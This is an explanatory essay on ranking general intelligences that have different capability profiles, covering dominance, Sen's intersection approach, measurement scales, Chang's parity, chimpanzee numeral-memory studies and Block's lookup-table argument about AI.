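# How to compare general intelligences that have different capability profiles

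## What is being compared: capabilities, profiles and kinds of ranking

Comparing general intelligences means ranking minds, or machines that do some of the work of minds, by how well they handle many different kinds of problem. Psychologists have ranked people in this way for more than a century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) would like to do the same with machines. People are easier to compare because they share basic abilities. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, observe that an employer choosing among adults can usually assume that every candidate perceives, reasons and communicates passably, and can consider only how they differ. We can't assume this when the candidates include other species and machines.

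A pocket calculator, a chimpanzee, an educated adult and an AI system of late 2026 have different capability profiles. The calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers in a fraction of a second on the power of a small solar cell, and none of the others can do that with so little power. The chimpanzee can cross a forest through the branches. According to Prunty and colleagues, the AI system's factual knowledge is vastly broader than any individual human's, but such systems are still fragile at perceiving and acting in cluttered natural surroundings. The adult can hold down a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six AI models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

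Almost nobody would rank a calculator first in general intelligence, however well it multiplies. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that computers solve many problems far better than brains do, yet people don't consider this intelligence. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, suggested a reason in April 2025, in a passage that Simon Willison (2025) reposted. Calculators and AI models are both superhuman at some tasks and bad at others, but the models also handle a wide range of intellectual work, including work that nobody trained them for. Breadth therefore seems to matter as well as skill at particular tasks, which makes two agents hard to rank when one has more breadth and the other has more skill.

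### Capabilities and profiles

In this report, an *agent* is anything that takes in information and acts on it. A *task* is a piece of work with some test of success. A *capability* is what an agent can reliably do on a kind of task, under stated conditions.

Prunty and colleagues explain the "reliably" with a high jumper. Knowing that the jumper has cleared 85 per cent of all attempts is nearly useless without the heights of the bars. If we know instead that the jumper clears anything up to two metres and fails above that, we can predict a failure at three. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes the same distinction between performance, which is the result on a particular test, and capability, which is a hidden property of the agent that explains why it does well on some tests and badly on others. A tester has to infer a capability from many tasks, and needs some idea of how much each task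 demands.

The "stated conditions" matter because tools can affect the result. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would test an AI system whole, including its built-in tools, since outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They admit that, by the same reasoning, a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory only if the system cannot look up the answer; if it can use a search engine, the question tests searching. At a minimum, they want human participants to have the same tools as the AI systems. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how much of the result is due to the tools.

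A *capability profile* is the list of an agent's levels of capability across many kinds of task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives each AI system a list of 18 numbers, one per ability, that is meant to stay the same when the test changes. Raw scores fall when the questions get harder. A level on a scale of demands is more stable because it marks roughly where the agent starts to fail, and adding questions far above that point barely changes it.

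The capabilities in the list are less fixed than the levels. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory and social cognition. Prunty and colleagues began with 18 capabilities and dropped two because the two AI models used to rate the test questions differed on how much each question required them. They then merged the remaining 16 into eight because questions that required one capability tended to require related ones. The length of a profile therefore depends partly on which capabilities the available test questions can distinguish.

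AI researchers call a profile *jagged* when its peaks and dips fall in places where a human's would not. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes an example from early access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2. From a single request, the model turned a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console and wrote six games for it, though Mollick knew of no public instructions for the conversion. When Mollick asked for a business, it screened 22 ideas and drew up a plan that Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have found impressive from a team of MBA students. It then rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course, taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941, as a website with notes on the poems drawn from Auden's own published writing. Mollick checked the site and found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", the next was a children's game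 with bells to ring, and the model confidently interpreted rhythm and word choice without taking account of what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each fault in minutes but had noticed none of them itself.

This is one user's experience, without scores, and Mollick is unsure whether the cause was the model's taste, its abilities or the instructions. Still, it is odd that the model did the research, coding and fact-checking well but failed to recognize, in the same job, that the result was dull. A profile with a single entry for "building websites" would not show this unevenness.

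### Capable, general, intelligent

People often confuse three questions about a pair of agents: which is more capable at some task, which is more general, and which is more intelligent. For example, a chess program is more capable than a chimpanzee at chess, but the chimpanzee is more general because it can find food, raise young and keep track of allies and rivals, none of which the program can do.

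*Generality* is how evenly an agent's success covers the range of tasks, regardless of how hard they are. An agent that could do every kind of easy task but no hard ones would be very general but not very capable. Burnell and colleagues likewise treat "highly capable" and "highly general" as two dimensions, and think an AI system needs both. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, records a disagreement over how finely to grade generality. Morris and colleagues sorted systems into narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that this makes generality all or nothing, and proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. People comparing agents have reason to prefer the five levels, because the two-way split treats all general agents as equally general.

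*General intelligence* is the capacity to reach many kinds of goals, or learn many kinds of tasks, in many kinds of situations. This definition is deliberately loose because accounts of intelligence differ. Wang, for example, treats intelligence as closer to a rate of learning, and calls what a system can already do its skill.

It helps to state the respect in which things are being compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes comparison as a three-place relation: X compared with Y with respect to V. When V is memory, most pairs of agents are easy to rank, given a decent test. Ranking them by intelligence is harder because intelligence includes many considerations, with no set way to weigh them.

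### Three invented agents

We will use three made-up agents to compare the results of applying different rules to the same scores. Each agent has a score from 0 to 100 on each of four kinds of task. A higher score means that the agent can reliably do more, under conditions that are the same for all three.

| Agent | Reasoning | Language | Spatial tasks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
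| B | 95 | 95 | 90 | 20 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

System A has about the same level of ability in every area. System B is brilliant at three things but forgets most of what it encounters. System C matches A except that it reasons slightly better. Which is the most intelligent?

It is hard to dispute that C ranks above A, since C is no worse at anything. Readers will disagree about how B compares with the other two, perhaps because they imagine the agents facing different tasks. B could be excellent help with a problem that takes an afternoon but hopeless on a project that lasts a month.

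### Ranking without numbers

Wang argues that comparison is more basic than measurement, so we shouldn't start by looking for a formula that turns each row of the table into one number. If we can measure a property properly, we can compare any two things that have it. But we can sometimes compare things without being able to measure them, because some pairs may not be comparable or there may be no natural unit. For example, a person can tell which of two stones is heavier by lifting them, without any notion of a kilogram.

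Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as intelligent as Y". A ranking has to be transitive, so that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z then X ≽ Z. When X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold, the two agents tie. In a *total order*, at least one of the two holds for every pair, and all the agents stand in single file, perhaps with some side by side. A *partial order* leaves some pairs for which neither holds, and those pairs are unranked. (Strict mathematical usage does not allow ties between different things. The looser usage here does.)

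Rectangles are a good model for comparing capability profiles. Suppose one rectangle ranks at least as high as another when it is at least as long and at least as wide. This partial order ranks a 6-by-4 rectangle above a 5-by-3 but leaves a 6-by-4 and a 10-by-1 unranked. Ranking by area or by perimeter gives a total order that preserves every ranking in the partial order, but the two total orders disagree about the unranked pair. Area puts the 6-by-4 first, 24 to 10, and perimeter puts the 10-by-1 first, 22 to 20.

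Wang expects at most a partial order even among versions of a single program, Wang's own reasoning system NARS. A design change that helps with some tasks may worsen performance on others, so the versions suit different environments at "roughly the same level of intelligence". There is even less reason to expect a single ranking across species and machines, and *Extended Intelligence* (2022) goes further, holding that any measure of intelligence is relative to an agent and a context.

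The word "roughly" in Wang's phrase makes it easy to mistake two unranked agents for two equal ones. Philosophers can tell these cases apart with a test that Ruth Chang named the Small Improvement Argument, which applies to the three agents here. Suppose someone judges that A is neither more nor less intelligent than B. C is a small improvement on A. If A and B were exactly equal, C would have to be more intelligent than B, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than the other. Yet it seems strange that five extra points of reasoning should be enough to make C more intelligent than B when their profiles are so different. If they are not enough, A and B are not equal.

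Someone who thinks that three scores of 90 or more outweigh a 20 will reject the opening judgement, on which the argument depends. Others accept the judgement but resist the conclusion. According to the encyclopedia entry, some of them say that there is a ranking but we don't know what it is. John Broome and others attribute the apparent lack of a ranking to vagueness. They argue that "at least as good as" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so one of the ordinary relations (better, worse or equal) may hold even though it is indeterminate which one. Chang accepts that none of these three relations holds between the two items, and adds a fourth, "on a par". Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, where neither seems less creative and their fields are too different for an exact tie.

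The right response depends on which of these diagnoses is correct. If A and B only look unranked because we know too little about them, more testing should help. If the problem is a vague word, more testing will not help but a sharper definition might, though where it draws the line will be somewhat arbitrary. If A and B really are unranked, any formula that puts one above the other depends on something beyond the facts about them.

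### What the scores carry

How well the numbers in the table of agents support a ranking depends on what kind of scale they are on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* sets out the standard classification, which the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens published in 1946. An *ordinal* scale gives only order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 8 to 9. An *interval* scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Celsius is an interval scale, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. A *ratio* scale, such as length in metres, has equal steps and a true zero.

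Stevens distinguished types of scale by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order. An interval scale allows multiplying every number by the same positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale allows only multiplication by a positive number.

B leads A by 25 points on reasoning, 25 on language and 20 on spatial tasks, but trails by 50 on memory, so B is ahead by 20 in total. But if the memory scores are only ordinal, we can relabel them in any way that keeps their order, for example by replacing the table's 20 with 5 and its 70 with 95. B then trails by 90 on memory, and A is ahead by 20 in total, even though neither agent has changed.

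This problem would remain even if each column had a proper interval scale, with equal steps between scores. We could still double all the memory scores, as if switching from metres to half-metres, and B's deficit of 50 would become 100. Adding across columns requires a *common unit*, a reason to treat a point of memory as worth as much as a point of language. Real profiles seldom have one. Prunty and colleagues grade the demands of test questions from 0 to 5 on each capability, and they warn that a 4 on working memory and a 4 on theory of mind (working out what others think) are both high but not equal in absolute terms.

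Burnell and colleagues score each of ten faculties as the percentage of a sample of educated adults that the system outperforms. This puts all ten on a common scale, but it shows only rank. A tiny gain in ability can move a system past many people where their abilities are similar, while a large gain at the top may move it past almost nobody. There is also no human ranking for abilities that people lack, such as perceiving by LiDAR (ranging with laser light), which Burnell and colleagues mention as something AI systems already have.

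Wang suggests giving a system an "IQ" of *p* if it is more intelligent than *p* per cent of the other systems that anyone has compared with it. Wang concedes that this figure is temporary, because it shifts whenever the pool of systems changes. A partial order creates a further problem. If C ranks above A, but B is unranked against both, C scores 50 because it ranks above one of the two other systems. A and B both score 0 because they rank above neither of the others, although nothing in the pool ranks above B. If the count excludes unranked pairs, B has no score.

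## When one agent can do everything another can

The general rule that puts System C above System A is *dominance*. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. To put this formally, let *s*(X, *t*) be agent X's score on task *t*, and let *T* be the set of tasks. X dominates Y when

*s*(X, *t*) ≥ *s*(Y, *t*) for every *t* in *T*, and *s*(X, *t*) > *s*(Y, *t*) for at least one *t* in *T*.

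C dominates A because it scores higher on reasoning (75 to 70) and ties on the other three tasks. B can't be ranked against either of them. It scores far higher on three tasks but lower on memory (20 to their 70), and a lower score on even one task rules out dominance.

The rule's main appeal is that it needs no common unit. Unlike a lead in total points, dominance stays the same if the scores are relabelled in any way that keeps the order within each column, so ordinal scores are enough. The rule also needs no agreed weights. Two people may disagree completely about how much memory matters, but as long as each gives every task some weight, both will find that C's total is higher than A's.

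Dominance is of limited use for comparing agents because it rarely holds. Suppose that a separate coin toss decided which of two agents was better at each task. The chance that one of them dominated the other would be 1 in 8 with four tasks, 1 in 512 with ten, and 1 in 131,072 with eighteen. Real abilities tend to go together, so dominance is more likely than this, but each added task gives the weaker agent another chance to do better at something. No human dominates a pocket calculator, for example, because it multiplies using so little power. A theorem about formal measures of intelligence shows that if the tasks include every computable environment, no agent dominates any other.

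### A chimpanzee against university students

Humans and chimpanzees look like a more promising pair. Human adults are far ahead in language, planning and teaching, so they would dominate chimpanzees on mental tasks unless chimpanzees did better on at least one. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported such a task.

Their chimpanzees already knew the order of the numerals 1 to 9. In the test, five numerals appeared at scattered positions on a touchscreen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The participant had to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals. The shortest exposure is about the time a human eye needs to move from the centre of the view to the edge. Roberts and Quillinan report in *The Chimp Challenge* that Ayumu, a young male, completed about 80 per cent of trials correctly at every exposure, while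 his mother, Ai, and nine human students scored between 20 and 40 per cent at 210 milliseconds. At 650 milliseconds the students were about level with Ayumu, according to Sohn's *Primate memory showdown*. If we treat the longest and shortest exposures as two tasks, Ayumu dominated the students, because he roughly tied with them on the first and far outscored them on the second.

But Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the humans had not. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the five-numeral task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy of about 79 per cent at 210 milliseconds. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two university students, who scored 90 per cent to Ayumu's 80, according to Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*. By then the original claim had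 spread widely. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, corrected a 2012 post that had said the chimpanzees won.

People do much worse with more numerals. Roberts and Quillinan turned the test into an online game, and about 170 people played some 16,500 trials. With five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less, 66 players had an average within 5 per cent of Ayumu's. With nine, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, or 3 per cent, and the best player got 18 per cent right. Matsuzawa had reported that Ayumu got about 80 per cent right with eight. The game was also easier than the original test, because its numerals always ran upwards from 1 without gaps.

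People might still catch up with more practice, since the typical player completed only 24 trials and players did better the more they had practised. However, Matsuzawa reports in *Primate Memory* that, on a related task, no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals, even after a great deal of practice. In that task, the squares appear only after the participant touches the first numeral.

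Researchers also disagree about which capability these tests measure. Read and colleagues doubt that Ayumu was using working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and think some camera-like image is more likely. They estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, against about seven for adult humans. They also argue that the tests demand less than they seem to. When the squares appear only after the first touch, a sequence of five numerals requires memory for just three positions, because the first numeral is still visible when he touches it and the last square is the only one left. Matsuzawa describes a trial in which a noise distracted Ayumu for about ten seconds, after which he turned back to the covered numerals and touched them in the right order. This suggests something more durable than a fleeting image, but a single incident doesn't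 show how much a chimpanzee can usually hold in mind.

Dominance is attractive because it doesn't require us to judge how much each task matters. If we drop inconvenient tasks from the list, we make that judgement anyway, by giving them a weight of zero. For example, someone could dismiss the numeral test as a perceptual trick and leave it out in order to conclude that humans dominate chimpanzees.

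### How finer tasks destroy dominance

On present evidence, trained humans do at least as well as the chimpanzee Ayumu with five numerals and worse with eight or nine. So whether they dominate him at remembering numerals depends on whether we count this as one task or several.

The same thing happens when we separate speed from accuracy. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023), in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, taught six chimpanzees to touch numerals up to 19 in ascending order, then compared four of them with six adults. The numerals stayed visible this time, so there was nothing to memorize. The humans were generally more accurate, and made no errors when all four numerals had one digit or all four had two. When all four had two digits, one chimpanzee, Cleo, got every trial wrong, while another, Pal, got every trial right. But all four chimpanzees responded faster than every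 human in every condition, taking about 700 milliseconds on average against about 1,000. The humans come out ahead as a group if we score the task by accuracy alone, but neither group dominates if speed is a separate entry in the profile. The chimpanzees had used the device almost daily for years, so practice may partly explain their speed.

We can remove C's dominance over A in the same way. Both score 70 on language. Suppose this is the average of a speaking score and a reading score, and that C gets 80 for speaking and 60 for reading, while A gets 60 and 80. A is now ahead on reading, so C no longer dominates it, even though neither agent has changed.

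Dividing broad scores into finer ones can remove dominance but never create it, provided that each broad score is a fixed average of the finer ones. This is because an agent that is at least as good on every part, and better on one, must also have the better average. Dominance on broad scores is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave a large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children were much better than the apes at social tasks and about equal at physical ones, which involved space, quantities and causes. The children come close to dominating if only those two categories are compared, but if every test is scored separately, a single test on which the apes did better would rule out dominance.

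### Ranking by every reasonable weighting

Under dominance, B does not rank above an agent that scores 21 on all four tasks, because B scores only 20 on memory. This seems too strict, since only someone who thought memory was almost all of intelligence would hesitate to put B first.

The economist Amartya Sen developed a less cautious rule than dominance for comparing inequality and living standards, where people also disagree about weights. Under his *intersection approach*, we collect all the weightings we consider reasonable and rank one item above another only when it comes out ahead under all of them. Dominance is the extreme case in which we admit every weighting that gives each task some weight. If Y beats X on even one task, a weighting that puts nearly all the weight on that task will favour Y, so we can't rank X above Y.

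To apply this to A and B, let *m* be the share of the weight that goes to memory, and divide the rest equally among the other three abilities. B averages 93.3 on those three, so its weighted score is

93.3 × (1 − *m*) + 20 × *m*.

A scores 70 whatever the weights. A and B tie when memory's weight, *m*, is 7/22, or about 32 per cent, and B scores higher than A unless *m* is above that. Dividing the remaining weight unequally makes little difference, since the tie always falls between about 29 and 33 per cent. C scores slightly higher than A, so B loses its lead over C at about 30 per cent.

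| Weight on memory | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70 | 75.0 | 71.3 | B, C, A |
| 31% | 70 | 70.6 | 71.2 | C, B, A |
| 40% | 70 | 64.0 | 71.0 | C, A, B |

C is ahead of A in every row because it dominates A. B ranks above both A and C if every reasonable weighting gives memory between 10 and 30 per cent. If the reasonable range is 20 to 40 per cent, B cannot be ranked against either of them, as was the case under dominance.

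The approach therefore requires less agreement than a formula does. People who can't agree on whether memory deserves 15 per cent or 25 can still agree that B comes first. But they have to agree on which weightings are reasonable. Allowing too many leaves most pairs unranked, while allowing too few means the ranking merely reflects the opinions of whoever drew up the list.

Weights also need a common unit, which dominance did not require. If we double every memory score, the tipping point falls from 32 per cent to about 19. We can't judge whether a 25 per cent weight on memory is reasonable until we have settled what one point on the memory scale represents.

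### What it means for two agents to be unranked

Suppose that the reasonable weights on memory run from 20 to 40 per cent, so that A and B are unranked. The small-improvement argument, set out step by step in *Parity of Value* (2007), gives a reason to deny that they are equal. If they were equal, C, which is slightly better than A, would have to rank above B, and it seems not to.

The argument should persuade only people who have no exact weights in mind, which probably includes almost everyone who uses the word "intelligent". Someone who divides the other weights equally and finds A and B exactly level must be giving memory 7/22 of the total. With those weights, C scores about 71.1 and B scores 70, so C ranks above B, as it should if A and B are equal. The same is true of any exact weighting under which A and B tie, as long as reasoning has some weight.

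John Broome's "standard configuration" compares one fixed item with a line of others. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) applies it to Mozart and a line of sculptors. Here the fixed item is B, and the line is made up of agents that each have the same score on all four tasks. B dominates the agent that scores 20 throughout and is dominated by the one that scores 95. With memory weights of 20 to 40 per cent, whether B ranks above an agent scoring between about 64 and 79 depends on the weighting. A, at 70, is in this range. Philosophers give three main accounts of such a range.

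The simplest view is that the two agents are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is more intelligent, they are not equally intelligent, and no other relation of comparison holds between them. On this view, it is a mistake to keep looking for the more intelligent one.

Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, holds instead that the two items are on a par. She uses a chain of small steps to argue that such hard cases are comparable. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad artist, because Mozart is clearly more creative. We can then improve Talentlessi a little at a time until we reach an artist as creative as Michelangelo. If no single small improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. In our case, we start with the agent that scores 20 throughout and improve it one point at a time until we reach A.

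Critics argue that the chain's first comparison may be easy only because Talentlessi is worse than Mozart in every respect, and that a later step might remove this dominance and make the pair incomparable. Our chain loses dominance at the first step, from 20 to 21. Yet B still seems clearly more intelligent than the agent at 21, so losing dominance can't be enough to make two agents incomparable. Elson's more damaging objection is that the chain resembles the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but we can't conclude that a single grain is a heap. If "comparable" is vague in the same way, a long series of harmless steps can lead to a false conclusion.

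Broome himself attributes the middle stretch to *vagueness*. His argument relies on the principle that if it is false that A is more intelligent than B, but not false that B is more intelligent than A, then B is more intelligent. Suppose the middle stretch contained truly incomparable agents and had blurred edges. Near the lower edge, it would be false that the agent in the line was more intelligent than B, and unclear whether B was more intelligent than that agent. The principle would then make B more intelligent, so the case would not be unclear after all. So either the stretch has perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe, or it is vague all the way through. Other philosophers reject the principle and have offered counterexamples.

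Vagueness seems the most natural account for intelligence. Nobody has fixed how much memory counts towards being intelligent, and each reasonable weighting is one way of making the word precise. "B is more intelligent than A" is then definitely true if it is true on all of them, which is the intersection approach again. Chang objects that once we stipulate that a borderline bald person counts as bald, there is nothing left to wonder about, but after stipulating a weight for memory we might still wonder whether it was the right one. This is a strong objection if intelligence has a nature that we could get wrong when choosing weights. It is less of a worry for an employer who wants help with a month-long project, because the project shows how much memory matters.

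### More capable or more intelligent

C dominates A, so none of this uncertainty affects their comparison. But dominance is a comparison of scores, and a higher score may not be a sign of more intelligence. The students who practised with flashed numerals became much better at that task and presumably no worse at any other. They therefore dominated their former selves, but hardly anyone would say the practice had made them more intelligent.

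Wang, who treats intelligence as closer to a rate of learning than to skill, has a principled reason to agree. Learning rate and skill roughly go together in people, who start with similar levels of skill, but a computer program can start out highly skilled and never learn anything. By this standard, improvements that Wang's own system, NARS, gained through training would not count as gains in intelligence. If C reasons better than A only because its makers trained it on more puzzles, C is more capable but may be no more intelligent, and A may be more intelligent if it learns faster.

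We could answer Wang by adding learning to the list of tasks, with scores for how quickly an agent picks up unfamiliar games, languages and tools. An agent that dominated another on this longer list would also learn at least as quickly, so its higher scores would be harder to dismiss as the result of training. But it could still dominate only because of a single extra ability, such as sensing magnetic north, that seems to have nothing to do with intelligence.

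## Which extra abilities make a mind more intelligent

Suppose a mind matches an ordinary adult's on every task and has one extra ability. A sense of magnetic north would add nothing to its intelligence, but the ability to grasp any subject after one reading would add a great deal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a mind that gains intellectual powers like this a "quality superintelligence". According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one of his chapters, such a mind could do intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't, without necessarily being faster or better at what humans already do.

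We can see what these judgements depend on by varying the added ability and holding everything else fixed. Philosophers and AI researchers invented most of the cases below for other purposes, so a few need adapting.

### An added sense

Humans can't detect electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Someone who woke up with an electric sense could find fish hiding in muddy water and would catch more of them, but hardly anyone would call that person more intelligent. Likewise, we don't think people become less intelligent when they go blind. This suggests that an added ability makes a mind more intelligent only if it involves processing information, not just sensing it.

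Senses are hard to classify because they usually involve both detecting signals and interpreting them. A microphone can pick up an echo, but a bat's brain has to work out from the echoes where a moth is and which way it is going. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage in which Bostrom writes that bats "interpret sonar signals better than man" and groups this skill with a calculator's arithmetic. They similarly think that human vision appears to show intelligence, because picking out objects in a cluttered scene takes extremely complex processing.

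We need to distinguish receiving a signal from interpreting it. A headset that turns echoes into a picture gives its wearer only a receiver, whereas gaining the part of a bat's brain that interprets echoes would add a good deal of information processing, and by this criterion should make a person more intelligent. Many people would still hesitate to call that person more intelligent, presumably because the processing serves a single purpose.

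### A faculty for reading code

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "sensory modality" to mean a whole perceptual system, including the brain areas that interpret its input. Humans have a modality for sight but none for computer code, so programmers have to work out what code does by abstract reasoning. Yudkowsky suggests that a mind with a modality for code might program better than humans even with "relatively primitive general intelligence".

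An earlier mailing-list message, *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), describes how a faculty for perceiving code would work. A person reading a program for playing noughts and crosses works out what each line does and builds up an idea of the whole. Unless the program is very small, the reader soon loses track of the code and reasons instead about what it is supposed to do. A mind with a codic cortex would see all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. A missing safety check would be as obvious to it as the edge of a knife is to us. One way to build the faculty would be to run each line on about a thousand random inputs and a hundred typical ones, to form a picture of the line's behaviour. The faculty would only perceive code, and the rest of the mind would write programs and decide what they were for.

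A special faculty for code plainly processes information, yet Yudkowsky suggests that a mind with one could be a superb programmer and still not be very intelligent in general. The natural explanation is that the faculty helps with little besides code. Another criterion, then, is how much an ability carries over to other tasks. Yudkowsky pictures a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes, and remarks that a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the rest of the surface. A spike in chess doesn't have this effect. The chess computer Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of positions, a method that was no use to it outside chess. Garry Kasparov, whom it beat, had no special faculty for chess. Yudkowsky thinks Kasparov relied on ordinary vision and on powerful concepts about what he saw.

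How general an ability is depends on who has it. Skill at reading code would have been useless to a medieval farmer, but it would help a modern engineer with banking systems, aircraft controls and anything else that runs on software. An AI system that could read and rewrite its own program might use that skill to improve all its other abilities. This case interests Yudkowsky most, although he expects human programmers to do most of the improving at first.

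We can also misjudge which abilities are narrow, and face recognition may be an example. Yudkowsky cites a suggestion, based on patients with brain damage, that the brain tissue used for this seemingly specialized skill also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise.

### An answer that nobody else can find

A *hash function* turns a piece of text into a short string of characters. Anyone can compute the hash of a given text, but if the function is secure, recovering the text from its hash is impractical. Suppose someone chooses a random string of 256 bits, computes its hash, and writes a program that prints the string whenever it receives that hash. The program needs only a few lines. Anyone else has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of guessing the string on each attempt.

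On this task, the program beats every human and every superintelligence that could fit in the physical universe, unless they look inside the program or trick someone into revealing the string. Telling a person the string gives them the same ability. They can then do something no other mind can, but they are no more intelligent than before.

Humans can learn a far wider variety of subjects than chimpanzees can, even though some puzzles are too hard for both. General intelligence is therefore real, and the difference between the two species is more than being good at different puzzles.

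Stored answers shouldn't all be discounted, because they are much of what makes an educated adult capable, from the times tables to the symptoms of measles. The secret string seems different because it is random, so nothing else follows from it. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 can quickly work out 7 × 80 or 14 × 8. Stored answers are useful elsewhere when a mind can connect them, and the ability to connect them looks intelligent.

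*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which a model learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The model first memorized the training examples, then learned a general method, and finally discarded what it had memorized. A tester who used only the training examples could easily have missed the change, because memorization is enough to get those right.

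### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He imagined the largest store of answers that anyone could need for an hour's conversation, which raises the question of whether a big enough store could amount to intelligence.

In Block's story, programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After the person's next remark, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block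 says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. According to the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the consensus among philosophers is that such a machine would not be intelligent.

Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. Two of his other examples help apply the case to an added ability. In one, a person who knows only English memorizes all the right replies for a conversation in Chinese. In the other, Jones uses a trick from a comic book to play two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. Both people perform impressively without gaining any of the understanding that their performance seems to show.

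No one could build the full table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that even if the judge is limited mostly to the 10,000 most common words, there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any particle. Block answers that a definition has to hold for imaginary cases as well as real ones, so the machine only needs to be logically possible. This is a fair argument against a definition, but it matters less for ranking real agents, since none of them has a table like that.

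A defender of the definition could also require the replies to come from a method that doesn't need an explosive amount of searching. Block responds that this concedes his point, since the definition now refers to how the agent works. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) builds the idea into a formula. A table of *m* entries, each *b* bits long, scores log₂ *m* ÷ (*m* × *b*). A thousand entries of ten bits score about 0.001, and a million entries of twenty bits score about 0.000001. Adding entries pushes the score towards zero, however good the answers are.

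### What the table proves about real machines

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment article in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, argued that AI does. It used a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied with an example like Block's machine in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous post about the article. He wrote that a large enough lookup table could handle any task that runs through a keyboard, but that nobody would call the table intelligent. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being larger than the visible universe.

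Maudlin's first point is correct, because Block's table shows that intelligence can't consist in producing good output. But his remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. He would have a strong case if they worked like Block's table. However, the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reviewed the models' behaviour and inner workings in 2024 and concluded, with some qualifications, that they were already more than approximate lookup tables.

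McDermott objects to the table on the basis of where it came from, starting with the case where actors made it. If an actor types Aunt Bertha's replies live, the judge is obviously talking to the actor. Actors could instead record a reply to every possible first remark before the judge makes one, and the judge would receive whichever recording fits. They could then work two turns ahead, then three, until they had recorded the whole hour in advance. McDermott sees no point along the way at which the judge stops talking to the actors. On this view, the table is a slow telephone line and doesn't count as a machine that passes the test by unintelligent means. Block himself calls the machine a conduit for its programmers' intelligence, but thinks it differs from a two-way radio because the judge's questions never reach the people who thought up the replies.

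McDermott's other possibility is that the table came from a computer program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and is as intelligent as she is. Programmers often speed up software by "unrolling" a loop, which means writing out its repeated steps in advance so that the computer has fewer checks to perform. Unrolling the program far enough would produce every reply it could give in an hour, which is the table. McDermott argues that the table would then be an optimized version of the program, with the same intelligence and a lifespan of one hour. In his view, it seems stupid only because we look at the simple search procedure and ignore the entries it searches.

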